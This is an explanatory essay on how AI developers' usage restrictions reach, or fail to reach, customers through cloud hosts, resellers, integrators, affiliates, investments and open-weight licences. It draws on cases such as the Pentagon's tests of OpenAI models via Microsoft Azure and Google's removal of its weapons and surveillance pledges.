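# How AI companies' use restrictions can be bypassed through partners, affiliates, investments and open models

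## How AI models reach customers and how a use rule becomes binding

Companies that develop large AI models publish rules on what people may do with them, usually called a usage policy or acceptable use policy. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, post theirs on their websites. Both companies, for instance, forbid developing weapons and restrict tracking and profiling individuals. Anyone who opens an account with the developer agrees to the rules when signing up.

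Many customers never open such an account. A ministry may buy a contractor's software with a model built in, a hospital may rent a model from the cloud company that already stores its records, and a programmer may download one and run it at home. The developer's rule applies to these customers only if something, usually a contract, extends it to them. Otherwise, a use that the developer would refuse in a direct sale can go ahead without anyone breaching a contract, which makes the route a workaround even if nobody planned it.

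### The companies between developer and user

The value chain is the set of companies between a model's developer and the person who uses it. The developer trains the model, which produces its weights, the files of numbers a computer needs to run it. The developer can keep the weights on servers it controls and sell access, so that customers send text and get text back but never receive the weights. It can also place the model with a host, a cloud company that runs the model on its own servers and sells access to it. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* list two hosted platforms, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Or the developer can publish the files as open weights, which anyone with enough hardware can run without asking for access.

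A reseller sells access to a model without building much on top of it. Carahsoft, which sells software to American government agencies, resells both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. An integrator builds the model into its own product, and the product's users may not know which company's model it uses. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires consumer chatbots to tell people that they are talking to an AI, but the operator does not have to mention Anthropic or Claude.

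An affiliate is a company under the same control as another. The *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (April 2025) of xAI, which develops the Grok models, defines control as the power to direct a company's management or ownership of at least 50 percent of its voting shares. A customer's affiliate may use xAI's service if the order form lists it, and the customer is then responsible for what the affiliate does. An investor receives shares for its money, but shares alone give it no access to the model and no duty under the usage policy, and they may not carry a vote. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to list on the stock market, its Class N shares, which carry no voting rights, are held mainly by "strategic business partners".

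One company can have several of these roles at once. Amazon and Google both own stakes in Anthropic, supply its computing power and resell its models through their cloud marketplaces, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. Sales through the two clouds grew from 11 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 32 percent in 2024 and 47 percent, about $2.16 billion, in 2025, according to figures that Reuters obtained from the confidential draft of the filing and 龙 relayed in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*. The two clouds kept roughly 16 cents of each dollar. They also collected 60 percent of the money that customers owed Anthropic at the end of 2025. Anthropic warned investors that a dispute with them could hurt its cash flow even where it has a direct contract with the customer, so knowing who bills a customer doesn't reliably show whose terms the customer has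 agreed to.

### Five kinds of rule

People tend to call any limit on the use of a model a "policy", which hides large differences in whom it binds.

Some of these limits are public principles, which state what a company intends to do or refuse to do. OpenAI's Principles for National Security Partnerships are an example. Reading such a statement doesn't bind a customer to anything. A company that departs from its principles risks mainly its reputation, unless consumer-protection law treats the broken promise as deception, in which case the law, rather than the principle, binds the company. A principle can become a firmer rule, though. OpenAI wrote its national security principles into its *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November 2026.

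A usage policy published on a website binds a customer only when the customer's contract makes it a term, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. An earlier edition of OpenAI's *Business Terms* incorporated the Usage Policies by name. xAI requires its enterprise customers to follow its acceptable use policy "as it may be updated from time to time", so they agree in advance to future changes.

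The commercial contract therefore makes the policy binding, but it can also loosen it. Anthropic reserves the right to sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that tailor the restrictions to the customer's mission and legal powers, if it judges the remaining limits and safeguards adequate. OpenAI grants exceptions case by case, each to one approved partner for one use under stated conditions. A negotiated exception like this is called a carve-out. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) tightened the policy but left existing agreements in force, including any express permissions in them. An outsider who reads only the public policy can't tell what a particular ministry may do.

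Copyright law reserves the copying, adapting and distributing of a protected work to its owner, and a licence is the owner's permission to do some of these things. Someone who copies without permission infringes even if they never signed anything, whereas a contract binds only its parties. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) grants such a licence for software that customers install on their own machines. Customers may copy and run it there, but they may not pass the permission on and must delete every copy when the licence ends. Copyright covers only the reserved acts, and an employee who types a question into a model on somebody else's server copies none of the model. Licences matter far more for open weights, where some developers use them to forbid military use.

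A statute binds everyone within its scope, whether or not they agreed to it, and can override a contract term. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* for American agencies that buy through Carahsoft, in a copy from July 2025, require the customer to defend Anthropic against lawsuits that arise from breaches of the Usage Policy. The clause does not apply to federal bodies because the Anti-Deficiency Act stops them from committing money that Congress has not granted them. It would apply to a private firm that bought on the same terms.

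### Why a contract stops at its parties, and what a flow-down clause adds

A contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it, a limit lawyers call privity of contract. If a tenant promises a landlord to keep no dogs and then lets a friend move in with one, the tenant has broken the contract, but the friend has not, because the friend never promised the landlord anything. Legal systems make exceptions, mostly to let an outsider claim a benefit that the contract meant for them. They very rarely let two parties impose a duty on a third who did not agree.

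Developers draft their terms with this in mind, and sometimes state the limit explicitly. The version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) for customers of its Irish company sets out an agreement between the user and Anthropic Ireland alone, and expressly excludes affiliates, licensors, distributors and service providers. xAI lets a business customer offer Grok to end users inside its own product, but states that this "does not create any direct contractual relationship" between xAI and those end users.

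A developer has to work through its customer to reach people it has no contract with. In older terms, from a copy saved in April 2024, Anthropic asked business customers to use "reasonable efforts" to make their own users comply. OpenAI's Services Agreement of May 2025 makes the customer responsible for everything end users do through the customer's application. An OpenAI agreement for government buyers also forbids the customer to let end users break OpenAI's policies. These clauses put pressure on the customer, but the end users themselves still haven't agreed to anything.

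A flow-down clause closes that gap by requiring the buyer to impose the same rule on its own customers. Under xAI's clause, the customer must make sure that its agreements with end users contain an acceptable use policy "substantially consistent with" xAI's and at least as protective of the customer and of xAI. If either company reasonably suspects that an end user has broken the rules, it must notify the other in writing, and the two must cooperate in good faith, which may include suspending the end user's account. The required protection is for the two companies, and a person whom an end user tracks or targets gets no rights from the clause.

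Even a perfect flow-down clause gives each party a claim only against the party it contracted with. If an agency misuses the product, the developer has to press the contractor, which then has to press the agency. The contractor may be reluctant to do so because the agency pays it. The clause is also weaker for users further down the chain. Where xAI allows end users to build their own products, it defines "End-Users" to include the people who use those products. But the duty applies to the customer's agreements, and the customer may well have no agreement with those people. The rule then binds them only if the company in between chose to repeat it in its own terms.

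### Coverage, remedy and visibility

A rule's effect at a given point in the chain depends on whether it applies to the party there (coverage), whether someone can enforce it (remedy), and whether anyone can see a breach (visibility). A rule can do well on one of these tests and badly on the others.

A developer can enforce its use rules fastest by controlling access. Anthropic may warn a user, or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate access, even if it only suspects a violation. This works only on accounts the developer can reach, so it can't stop someone from running a copy of the weights on their own machine. Claiming damages is slower. xAI caps most claims under its agreement at twelve months' fees, but it lifts the cap for breaches of the section that contains its use restrictions, so a customer who breaks them could owe more than it ever paid.

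Whether an AI company can see how customers use its model depends on whose servers run it. On Bedrock and Vertex AI, the hosting arrangement gives Anthropic no access to customers' prompts or the model's answers. The exception is a class of "Covered Models", for which customers agree that Anthropic may keep this material and review it for safety, even if they had negotiated shorter retention. With any other model on those platforms, a forbidden use could breach every document in the chain, and Anthropic would have to learn of it from the customer, the host or press reports.

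### Whom the current Anthropic and OpenAI policies cover

Anthropic's Usage Policy applies to "anyone who submits inputs to Anthropic's products or services", including customers who reach Claude "through cloud providers and authorized resellers" and the end users of products that integrate Claude. It also bans reselling or relaying access by unauthorised means. This version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page from ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. ConductAtlas' summary of the September 2025 version, in *Anthropic Usage Policy*, mentions only "authorized resellers and passthrough access" as indirect routes, so the current wording is at least more explicit about clouds and integrators.

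OpenAI makes its November policy binding with one sentence: "Your use of OpenAI services must follow these Usage Policies". OpenAI doesn't mention cloud providers or resellers there, so readers have to look elsewhere to find out whether a model that another company runs and sells, as Microsoft does with Azure OpenAI, counts as an OpenAI service. In November, OpenAI also began requiring prior review and approval for companies that give third parties direct access to its models, which it calls model-access intermediaries. The requirement doesn't cover applications that only use a model to power their own features. Separately, anyone who wants to use the services for national security, law enforcement or intelligence purposes needs OpenAI's approval for that use.

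Anthropic's text has broader coverage than OpenAI's, and a cloud customer can hardly argue that the policy was never meant for it. But the text alone can't bind an end user who never agreed to it. OpenAI's text addresses the account holder, the party a developer can most easily hold to an agreement. It doesn't mention the people behind the account. Databricks, a data-platform company, has copied OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) into its own documentation, but whether the rule binds Databricks' customers depends on what they signed with the company.

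### An invented example: one query, four organisations

Suppose an analyst at a law-enforcement agency asks a contractor's case-management product to reconstruct a man's movements from six months of stored phone-location records. The agency holds the records lawfully, and the man doesn't know this is happening. The product sends the request to a model that runs on a third company's cloud, and the model's developer has terms like Anthropic's.

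| Party | What it has accepted | What it has not accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | The agency's rules for staff; perhaps a notice on the product's log-in page | The developer's terms and usage policy; the cloud company's terms |
| Agency | Its purchase contract with the contractor, with whatever use rules the contractor put in | The developer's terms and usage policy, unless the purchase contract includes them |
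| Contractor | The developer's commercial terms, including the usage policy; the cloud company's customer agreement and policies; the purchase contract with the agency | Nothing relevant |
| Cloud company | Its hosting and distribution contract with the developer; its customer agreement with the contractor | The purchase contract between contractor and agency |

The contractor must follow two sets of rules because Anthropic requires customers on a cloud marketplace to comply with the marketplace's policies as well as Anthropic's. The analyst, by contrast, may have agreed to none of the three companies' rules on AI.

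Anthropic forbids tracking a person's location without consent, including "through analysis of previously collected data", and its definition of a user covers the analyst. But neither the analyst nor the agency promised Anthropic anything. Any breach would be the contractor's, for what happened inside its product, and the extent of its liability depends on how the developer worded the contractor's responsibility for end users. The developer could cut the contractor off, but that might shut down the product for every other agency that uses it. The contractor could act against the agency if it wrote a matching rule into the purchase contract. On an ordinary hosted model, the developer would not have seen the query.

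If OpenAI were the developer, the contractor would not need approval as an intermediary, since it only integrates the model. It would need approval for the law-enforcement purpose, because OpenAI's public policy prohibits customers from law-enforcement use without permission. If OpenAI gave that approval, a query within the approved conditions would not break any rules.

An agency that skips the contractor and orders Claude through the reseller Carahsoft accepts the rule directly. Under Anthropic's terms for such orders, the agency contracts with Anthropic itself, and the Usage Policy is attached to the order. Updates to the policy do not apply until the current order ends, unless the law requires the change or the agency buys more in the meantime. An agency whose one-year order began in October 2026 could therefore work under the old policy until autumn 2027. Anthropic may suspend or terminate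 the agency's use for a breach as far as the law on federal contract disputes permits, but it has also agreed to keep performing while such a dispute is pending.

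## What counts as a workaround, and what is a breach, an exception or a change of policy

If an agency ordered Claude through Carahsoft and used it to track a suspect's phone without a negotiated exception, it would breach its agreement with Anthropic. If the agency instead bought the same tracking from a software company, and none of the contracts between the developer, the software company and the agency prohibited it, that would be a workaround, because the tracking would go ahead without anyone breaching a contract.

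Journalists use "workaround" more loosely. Gizmodo described an "apparent workaround" when it covered a Wired report that the Pentagon had tested OpenAI's models through Microsoft while OpenAI still banned military use. "Apparent" is a sensible hedge, because whether something is a workaround depends on contracts that outsiders rarely get to read.

### Four conditions

A use counts as a workaround when all of these hold:

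1. The developer's rules would forbid this customer this use in a direct sale.
2. The developer's model, or its money, helps to serve the use.
3. Nobody in the value chain breaks a clause that binds them.
4. The developer benefits from the arrangement, or could have set terms that ruled the use out.

The first condition concerns what the customer does with the model. Anthropic states that its prohibitions "do not categorically prohibit use by any particular industry or line of business", so a defence ministry that uses Claude to summarise procurement rules is not bypassing a restriction. If the ministry used Claude to write fire-control software, it would be doing something Anthropic bans by name.

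The second condition includes money because a developer can fund a company whose product it would refuse to offer itself. The fourth excludes events that the developer had no part in. For example, a thief who copies a model's weights and sells them to a weapons maker breaks the law, but it would be odd to call the theft a gap in the developer's policy. The thief doesn't breach a contract either, because the thief never signed one.

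A developer meets the fourth condition if it satisfies either half. Earning royalties under a contract it can no longer change is enough, and so is giving a model away under a licence it wrote.

### Whether knowledge or intent should count

Two ideas from legal scholarship resemble the workaround, and both involve intent. McBarnet's *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (2001) describes "creative compliance", which means obeying the letter of a law while defeating the policy behind it. One of its examples is the "orphan subsidiary" of the 1980s. British companies had to include their subsidiaries' debts in their accounts, and the law defined a subsidiary as a company in which the parent owned more than half the equity or controlled who sat on the board. A parent could split the shares equally with its bank, let each side appoint half the directors, and give its own directors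 two votes each. The parent then won every vote, but the company did not legally count as its subsidiary, so the company's debts stayed out of the parent's accounts.

McBarnet stresses that loopholes alone don't produce such schemes; somebody has to treat the law as material to work on and do the legal work. *Compliant Subversion* (Hutt 2017) likewise describes deliberate attempts to make legal protections unworkable while complying on the surface.

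A tax authority loses money when a company avoids its rules, but an AI developer may earn money when a customer bound by its usage policy gets a forbidden use elsewhere in the chain. The developer therefore has less reason to look for gaps, and a gap that nobody designed can last for years.

Meyer and Rowan (1977) argue in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt many formal rules and departments because these make them look legitimate, whether or not they help with the work. Following all the rules strictly would interfere with the work, so organisations let what people do differ from the formal structure, which sociologists call decoupling. They rely on "a logic of confidence and good faith" instead of inspection. An AI company would fit this description if its policy staff wrote a ban on surveillance, its sales staff signed a hosting deal, and nobody had the job of checking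 the deal against the ban.

That theory is about organisations in general, so it can't establish that any particular AI company behaves this way. But it suggests examining whether a company that publishes detailed rules also checks on customers further down the chain. The evidence about Anthropic is mixed. Its terms require agencies that buy through Carahsoft to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify who they are and how they use the service. But on the cloud platforms, as described earlier, Anthropic usually cannot see prompts.

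It seems better to leave knowledge and intent out of the definition of a workaround and to consider them when assigning blame. The main argument for including intent is fairness, since "workaround" sounds like an accusation and a company that overlooked a gap deserves a milder word than one that created it deliberately. But evidence of intent is in emails and unpublished contracts, so outsiders could almost never apply the word. A person whose phone an agency tracks is also no better off if the gap was an accident, and the developer would close it the same way, by changing its terms.

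The philosophers Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) that someone can be complicit in another's wrong without sharing the wrongdoer's aim, if they contributed to it and knew, or should have known, that they were doing so. How much blame they deserve depends on, among other things, how bad the wrong is, how freely they contributed and how much their contribution mattered. A developer whose model reconstructs a man's movements contributes far more than one that owns a small stake in the company selling the product.

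Unlike complicity, a workaround also doesn't require that the use be wrong. Anthropic's ban on tracking people without consent expressly includes monitoring in law enforcement investigations, so it would cover police tracing a kidnapper's phone under a court order. If the police did this through a partner's product with no such rule, the case could meet all four conditions for a workaround, even though many people would approve of the use.

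### Breaches

A breach happens when somebody breaks a rule that binds them. For example, researchers with ties to the Chinese military committed a breach when they adapted Meta's Llama model, because its licence forbade military use.

A developer can turn a potential workaround into a breach by explicitly banning it. Anthropic prohibits customers from evading a suspension by using another account, giving access to someone it has banned, or routing requests through consumer subscriptions. It also bans using Claude to "build, improve, or enhance" tools for the surveillance it prohibits. An integrator that wrote such a tool with Claude's help would break that rule even if the finished product contained no AI model.

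New rules tend to lead to new ways around them, though. McBarnet describes how British financial firms avoided national insurance, a payroll tax, by paying bonuses in shares. When the government extended the tax to anything traded on a recognised exchange, the firms switched to fine wine. According to *Good Faith and Law Evasion*, a law review article, repeatedly revising narrow rules is costly and may still leave the law out of date, while broad standards inevitably cover conduct they should not. Anthropic revises its usage policy every year. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says that most of the latest changes clarify existing rules, and that the company drew on misuse it had seen over the past year in surveillance, weapons development and influence operations.

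The claim that nobody broke a clause is often unproven. McBarnet points out that no one can know whether a scheme is "perfectly legal" until it has won or lost in court, and that many schemes continue because nobody challenges them. The same is true of contracts between developers and their partners, which are mostly secret. An outsider can often show that someone used a model in a way the developer's public rules forbid, but it is much harder to show that no contract forbade that use.

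### Declared exceptions

In June 2024 Anthropic made Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet available through Amazon's government cloud and its marketplace for American intelligence agencies. In the announcement, Anthropic described contractual exceptions to its Usage Policy for "carefully selected government agencies". The exceptions allowed these agencies to use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, for instance to combat human trafficking, identify covert influence or sabotage campaigns, or give early warning of military activity. The bans on disinformation campaigns, censorship, malicious cyber operations and designing or using weapons still applied. Anthropic limited the exceptions to models at AI Safety Level 2, one of the tiers it uses to rank its models by risk.

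An agency that uses Claude to analyse foreign intelligence under these terms is not using a workaround, even if it reaches Claude through Amazon. Anthropic permits that agency to use Claude for that purpose, so the first condition is not met. The same is true of American agencies that use Llama under Meta's later exception.

Anthropic's 2024 announcement listed the uses it had allowed and those it still refused. The current policy's clause on tailoring restrictions for governments is much more open. It lists no permitted uses and no bans that must stay in place, sets no ceiling on the model's risk tier, and does not reserve exceptions for American agencies. ConductAtlas' *Government Customer Contract Carve-Out* (2026) includes a copy from March with the same sentence, so Anthropic left the wording unchanged when it revised the policy in the autumn.

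A journalist who discovers a ministry using Claude to track people would therefore need to see the ministry's contract to tell whether the use was an exception, a breach or a workaround. The clause mentions only governmental customers, so it may not cover a private company that sells software to an agency. An exception in the agency's contract would not by itself change what the contractor has promised Anthropic.

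### Google's change of policy

A developer can also stop forbidding the use. A well-known example began with Project Maven, in which Google developed AI for the American military to analyse drone footage. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reported that thousands of employees signed a petition against the project in April 2018 and that dozens resigned the following month. Google published a set of AI principles in June and did not renew the Maven contract.

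The principles included four kinds of application that Google would not "design or deploy":

- technologies likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people
- surveillance that breaks "internationally accepted norms"
- technologies meant for purposes that conflict with international law or human rights, as most countries understand them

Google said it would keep working with governments and the military in other areas, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment and search and rescue. Stanford CIS's *Google just released a set of ethical principles* quotes Peter Asaro, a media scholar who had campaigned against the Maven work. He called the weapons pledge "really strong" but thought the surveillance wording left too much room, because norms differ around the world, and he asked who and what dictates them.

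On 4 February 2025 Google removed its pledges on weapons and surveillance, as Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported the next day. Google argued in *Responsible AI*, the post announcing the new principles, that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that countries were competing for leadership in it, and that democracies should lead. It said companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security". It replaced the four exclusions with promises to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to weigh whether a project's benefits "substantially outweigh" its risks. Google (2026) says the revised principles still guide its work.

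The change was public, but Google didn't make it easy to notice. Google's post covers the update under a heading about principles, halfway through an article on an annual report, and doesn't mention weapons or surveillance. Readers learned from journalists and groups such as Amnesty International what Google had removed. In Amnesty's *Google’s Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI* (2025), researcher Matt Mahmoudi called the decision a "dangerous precedent".

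The American privacy group EPIC went further in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), accusing Google of breaking a promise. People who make a promise can't normally release themselves from it, so if the pledge was a promise, announcing its end did not settle whether Google had broken it. In Google's favour, it had said in 2018 that it was willing to adapt its approach over time, and it had not committed to keeping the four exclusions permanently.

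A change of policy removes the first condition, but only from the date of the change. If a partner was already supplying the forbidden use before then, that earlier supply remains a workaround. The date matters for OpenAI too, which dropped its blanket ban on military use in January 2024, as The Intercept (2024) reported.

### The company's defence

A developer whose model turns up in a forbidden use through a partner can defend itself in three steps:

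1. A usage policy governs only the service whose terms include it.
2. The partner's product is a different service with its own terms.
3. Therefore a customer who does something the policy forbids, but does it with the partner's product, violates nothing.

Microsoft gave a short version when a spokesperson told Wired that the government's use of Azure OpenAI fell under Microsoft's terms.

The first step is sound as contract law, but each developer decides how much its policy covers, and some have drafted theirs broadly. Anthropic's policy names the end users of partners' products, so the company could hardly argue that the policy does not concern them.

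The second step is a matter of degree. Some partners add a lot, such as their own data, filters and support staff, and take legal responsibility for the result. Google acknowledged such differences in 2018, when it said it would consider whether it was "providing general-purpose tools, integrating tools for customers, or developing custom solutions". The 2025 post keeps a similar distinction, which is a reasonable guide to how deeply a developer is involved. However, a host that runs an unmodified model under its own brand adds nothing that affects tracking, because the same weights still turn phone records into a map of someone's movements.

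British lawmakers faced a similar argument over orphan subsidiaries. From 1989, the law also took into account whether the parent dominated the other company in practice, however it had arranged the shares and board seats. Applied to AI, the test would be whether the developer's model does the forbidden work, regardless of who sells the product.

The conclusion follows if both premises hold, but it answers only an accusation of breach. Most critics are accusing the developer of something else.

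### The consistency argument and its critics

The critics' argument has three premises:

1. Readers take the policy as a promise about the technology, wherever people use it.
2. The developer profits when a partner sells the forbidden use.
3. The developer could have made the partner impose the same rule.

They conclude that a developer that lets the sale go ahead acts inconsistently with what it told the public.

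How well the first premise holds depends on the document. Google called its 2018 principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development", which sounds like a promise about its own conduct, and EPIC read it that way. A usage policy is less like a promise, since it consists mainly of instructions to users, and a company that forbids its customers to do something hasn't promised that nobody will ever do it with the technology. Still, Anthropic says its policy is meant to prevent its products from being used to "create or contribute to real-world harm", so a reader could fairly expect Anthropic to care about harm that reaches people through a partner.

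Critics had the second premise in mind when OpenAI changed its policy. Lucy Suchman and Sarah Myers West, two researchers interviewed by The Intercept, both pointed to OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, a major defence contractor that had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and resells its tools. Sales through two cloud platforms made up almost half of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. But suppliers profit from nearly everything their customers do, including things the suppliers dislike, so profiting from a use doesn't show that they endorse it. Revenue gives a developer a motive to leave a gap open, but showing that the developer acted on that motive takes evidence about the particular deal.

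Anthropic's terms with Carahsoft support the third premise, because they bind government customers to the Usage Policy even though a reseller takes the order. Not every developer can insist on this, since a young company that depends on a cloud provider for computing power may have to accept the provider's terms. It could still refuse to supply the model, so "we could not impose terms" usually means that refusing would have done the company too much harm. Having to close would be a good excuse for supplying the model anyway, but losing a single contract would be a poor one.

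Even if all three premises hold, the consistency argument requires less of a developer than most critics want. A developer can become consistent by extending its rule to its partners, by stating in the policy that the rule doesn't cover partners' products, or by deleting the rule. After February 2025, nobody could accuse Google of evading its weapons pledge through a partner, because the pledge no longer existed. Amnesty still objected because it opposed AI weapons and mass surveillance themselves, and defending that position requires an argument about those uses rather than a charge of hypocrisy. The consistency argument does support a duty for developers to tell readers when they know a rule doesn't cover partners' products.

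### Four test cases

**A licence older than the policy.** Suppose a developer sells a partner a permanent licence to run and resell its model, with no limits on use. Three years later the developer bans weapons work, but the partner keeps supplying the model to a weapons laboratory. If the developer still collects a royalty, it benefits, and the supply is a workaround from the day of the ban. If the partner paid once at the start, the answer depends on whether the developer "could have set terms". It could have done so in the original contract, but it would be harsh to blame it for failing to predict its own policy. It is fairer to consider what the developer could have done once the ban existed. The old model then falls outside the definition of a workaround, but any new model the developer adds to the deal without the ban falls inside it. The developer's defence is strongest in the case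 of the old model, but it does not excuse announcing the ban without mentioning the licence.

Suppose a contractor rents a model from a host and uses it to build a tracking product. The developer's contract with the host has no use rules for the host's customers, and the developer never sees the prompts. This is a workaround, even though the developer didn't know about it, because nobody asked the contractor about surveillance. If the contractor had lied on an application form that asked, it would probably be a breach. By Lepora and Goodin's test, the developer's blame depends on whether it should have known. A developer that agreed to a contract with no right to ask about customers partly chose its ignorance, particularly if it had obtained that right elsewhere. It has a much better excuse if the host concealed the contractor's business.

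A developer bans surveillance on its paid service but also releases an open-weight model under a licence with no such ban. A stranger downloads the model and uses it to track a former romantic partner. The developer earns nothing from this, so the critics' premise about profit fails. The case still meets the definition of a workaround, because the developer wrote the licence and could have included the ban. If it had, the stranger would be in breach, but the person being tracked might be no safer, because nobody would be monitoring how the model was used. If the developer had never banned surveillance anywhere, the case would fail the first condition of the definition, and critics would have to argue that the developer should have had a rule.

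A developer makes a passive investment in a surveillance company, buying 3 percent of its shares, taking no board seat and supplying no technology. If the shares are newly issued, the money goes to the company. The purchase then counts as a workaround, provided the money helps to pay for a surveillance product that the developer would refuse to sell, and not for an unrelated line of business. The developer stands to gain if the company does well, and it could have asked for conditions before investing. If it buys the shares from another investor on a stock exchange, the purchase is not a workaround, because the money goes to the seller and not to the company. In both cases, the developer's promise about its technology gives critics little support, because the promise doesn't cover products that don't contain that technology. Critics would need a promise about how the developer invests its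 money, separate from its usage policy.

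## Cloud hosts that sell a model under their own terms

A cloud host needs a licence from the developer before it can run a model and sell access to it. It then sells the model alongside its other services, such as storage and databases. Most customers who want the model already have an agreement with the host, so they can start using it without signing anything new.

When a cloud host sells a model under its own terms, there are two contracts, one between the developer and the host and one between the host and the customer. If the second contract leaves out the developer's usage policy, the host's own rules determine what the customer may do. The developer can prevent this by requiring the host, in the licence, to include the policy in its customer contracts.

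Government agencies have reasons unrelated to use rules for buying a model through a cloud company. The company has usually passed their security reviews, and an existing contract can spare them months of tendering.

### OpenAI's ban and the Pentagon's tests on Azure

In 2023 OpenAI's usage policies banned "activity that has high risk of physical harm", including "weapons development" and "military and warfare", according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, sold OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud as the Azure OpenAI Service. That June it opened the service to customers of Azure Government, its cloud for US government agencies. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Is Bringing OpenAI’s GPT-4 AI Model to US Government Agencies* (2023) reported that this gave them access to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most powerful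 model. The Defense Department was one of those customers. An official at its Defense Technical Information Center, which collects and shares military research, confirmed to Bloomberg that the centre would experiment with the models.

In 2026 Wired reported that the Pentagon had experimented with Azure OpenAI in 2023, while the ban was in force. Wired relied on unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban*. A Microsoft spokesperson confirmed to Wired that the service became available to the US government in 2023 and that Microsoft's terms governed it. The spokesperson did not say when the Pentagon first got access, but said the service was not approved for top-secret work until 2025.

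It is well established that Microsoft offered OpenAI's models to government customers during the ban, and that one Defense Department office planned to try them. The claim that Pentagon staff tried them before January 2024 rests on Wired's unnamed sources, though Bloomberg's earlier report makes it easy to believe. Neither Bloomberg nor Gizmodo described what the staff asked the models to do.

OpenAI listed "military and warfare" as an example of activity with a high risk of physical harm. It could therefore have argued that the ban didn't cover a librarian at the Technical Information Center asking GPT-4 to summarise a paper on jet engines, since that puts nobody in danger. The Intercept thought the ban would seemingly rule out any official use by the Defense Department, which is the more natural reading.

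If The Intercept is right, the tests were probably a workaround, since they used OpenAI's model for the Pentagon, which OpenAI would have had to refuse as a direct customer. OpenAI probably also earned money from them, because Microsoft paid it a share of the revenue from reselling its products until the two companies ended the arrangement in April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). It is unclear whether anyone broke any contract terms. Microsoft's statement implies that nobody did, but Microsoft has an interest in saying so, and the licence between the two companies is secret.

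OpenAI removed the ban on 10 January 2024, in a rewrite that it said would make the policy "clearer" and "more readable". The new version prohibited users from harming themselves or others, and gave developing or using weapons as an example. OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix told The Intercept that the company wanted to pursue "national security use cases that align with our mission", such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He would not say whether the rule against harm covered all military use. In 2023 OpenAI had also declined to tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the plainer ban, so that ban may have done little to restrain even direct customers.

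### The DALL-E pitch and the sale to US Africa Command

Microsoft also suggested military uses to the Pentagon while OpenAI's ban was in force. At an October 2023 US Space Force seminar to teach Defense Department staff about AI, a Microsoft employee showed slides listing "common" federal uses of OpenAI's tools. One was using DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to create pictures for training battle management systems, according to The Intercept's *Microsoft Pitched OpenAI’s DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military* (2024). These systems give commanders an overview of a battle and help them direct artillery and identify targets for airstrikes.

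The slides did not explain how this would work. The Intercept guessed that DALL-E would produce synthetic training data, such as large numbers of fake aerial photographs of tank columns, from which military software would learn to recognise real ones. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had done contract work for OpenAI, doubted that this would help, because image models of the time could not draw the right number of fingers. Microsoft said it had pitched the idea but had not started doing it.

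Microsoft and OpenAI pointed The Intercept to different usage policies. Microsoft said its own policies would apply if the Pentagon used any OpenAI tool through a contract with Microsoft. OpenAI's spokesperson said that OpenAI had no part in the presentation and had sold nothing to the Defense Department, and that OpenAI's policies prohibit using its tools to develop weapons or injure people. If Microsoft was right, OpenAI's policies did not govern the use The Intercept asked about, so citing them could reassure only readers who didn't know whose terms applied. According to The Intercept, OpenAI had also presented at the seminar, so it must have known that the Pentagon was looking to buy AI, although that doesn't show it had seen Microsoft's slides.

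By the following autumn, US Africa Command, which oversees American military operations across Africa, had bought the service. In a procurement document dated 30 September 2024, it explained why it wanted to buy Azure services directly from Microsoft without considering other suppliers. The purchase would fall under the Pentagon's $9 billion Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability contract. The command listed "OpenAI tools" among the features that made Microsoft's cloud "essential" to its mission, according to The Intercept's *U.S. Military Makes First Confirmed OpenAI Purchase for War-Fighting Forces*. The purchase was worth less than $15 million, but that figure covers all the cloud services, and the share spent on OpenAI's models is unknown.

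This purchase is harder to classify than the 2023 tests because OpenAI by then accepted some national security work. It might well have approved a direct sale to Africa Command for summarising reports on militant groups, but choosing targets for drone strikes would have been hard to reconcile with its rule against harming others. The document describes the intended uses only in general terms, as analysing large amounts of data and responding faster to threats. OpenAI told The Intercept that it had no partnership with Africa Command and referred questions about the sale to Microsoft, which did not immediately respond.

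### OpenAI's models and the Israeli military

The most detailed figures on military use through Azure concern Israel. *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025) reports an Associated Press investigation based on internal company data and documents, and on interviews with current and former officials and employees. The documents showed that the Israeli military bought OpenAI's models through Azure. In March 2024, its use of Microsoft's and OpenAI's AI was nearly 200 times higher than before the week leading up to the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Its data on Microsoft's servers had doubled by July 2024 to more than 13.6 petabytes, about 350 times the storage needed for every book in the Library of Congress. Its use of Microsoft's computing power rose by almost two-thirds in the first two months of the war.

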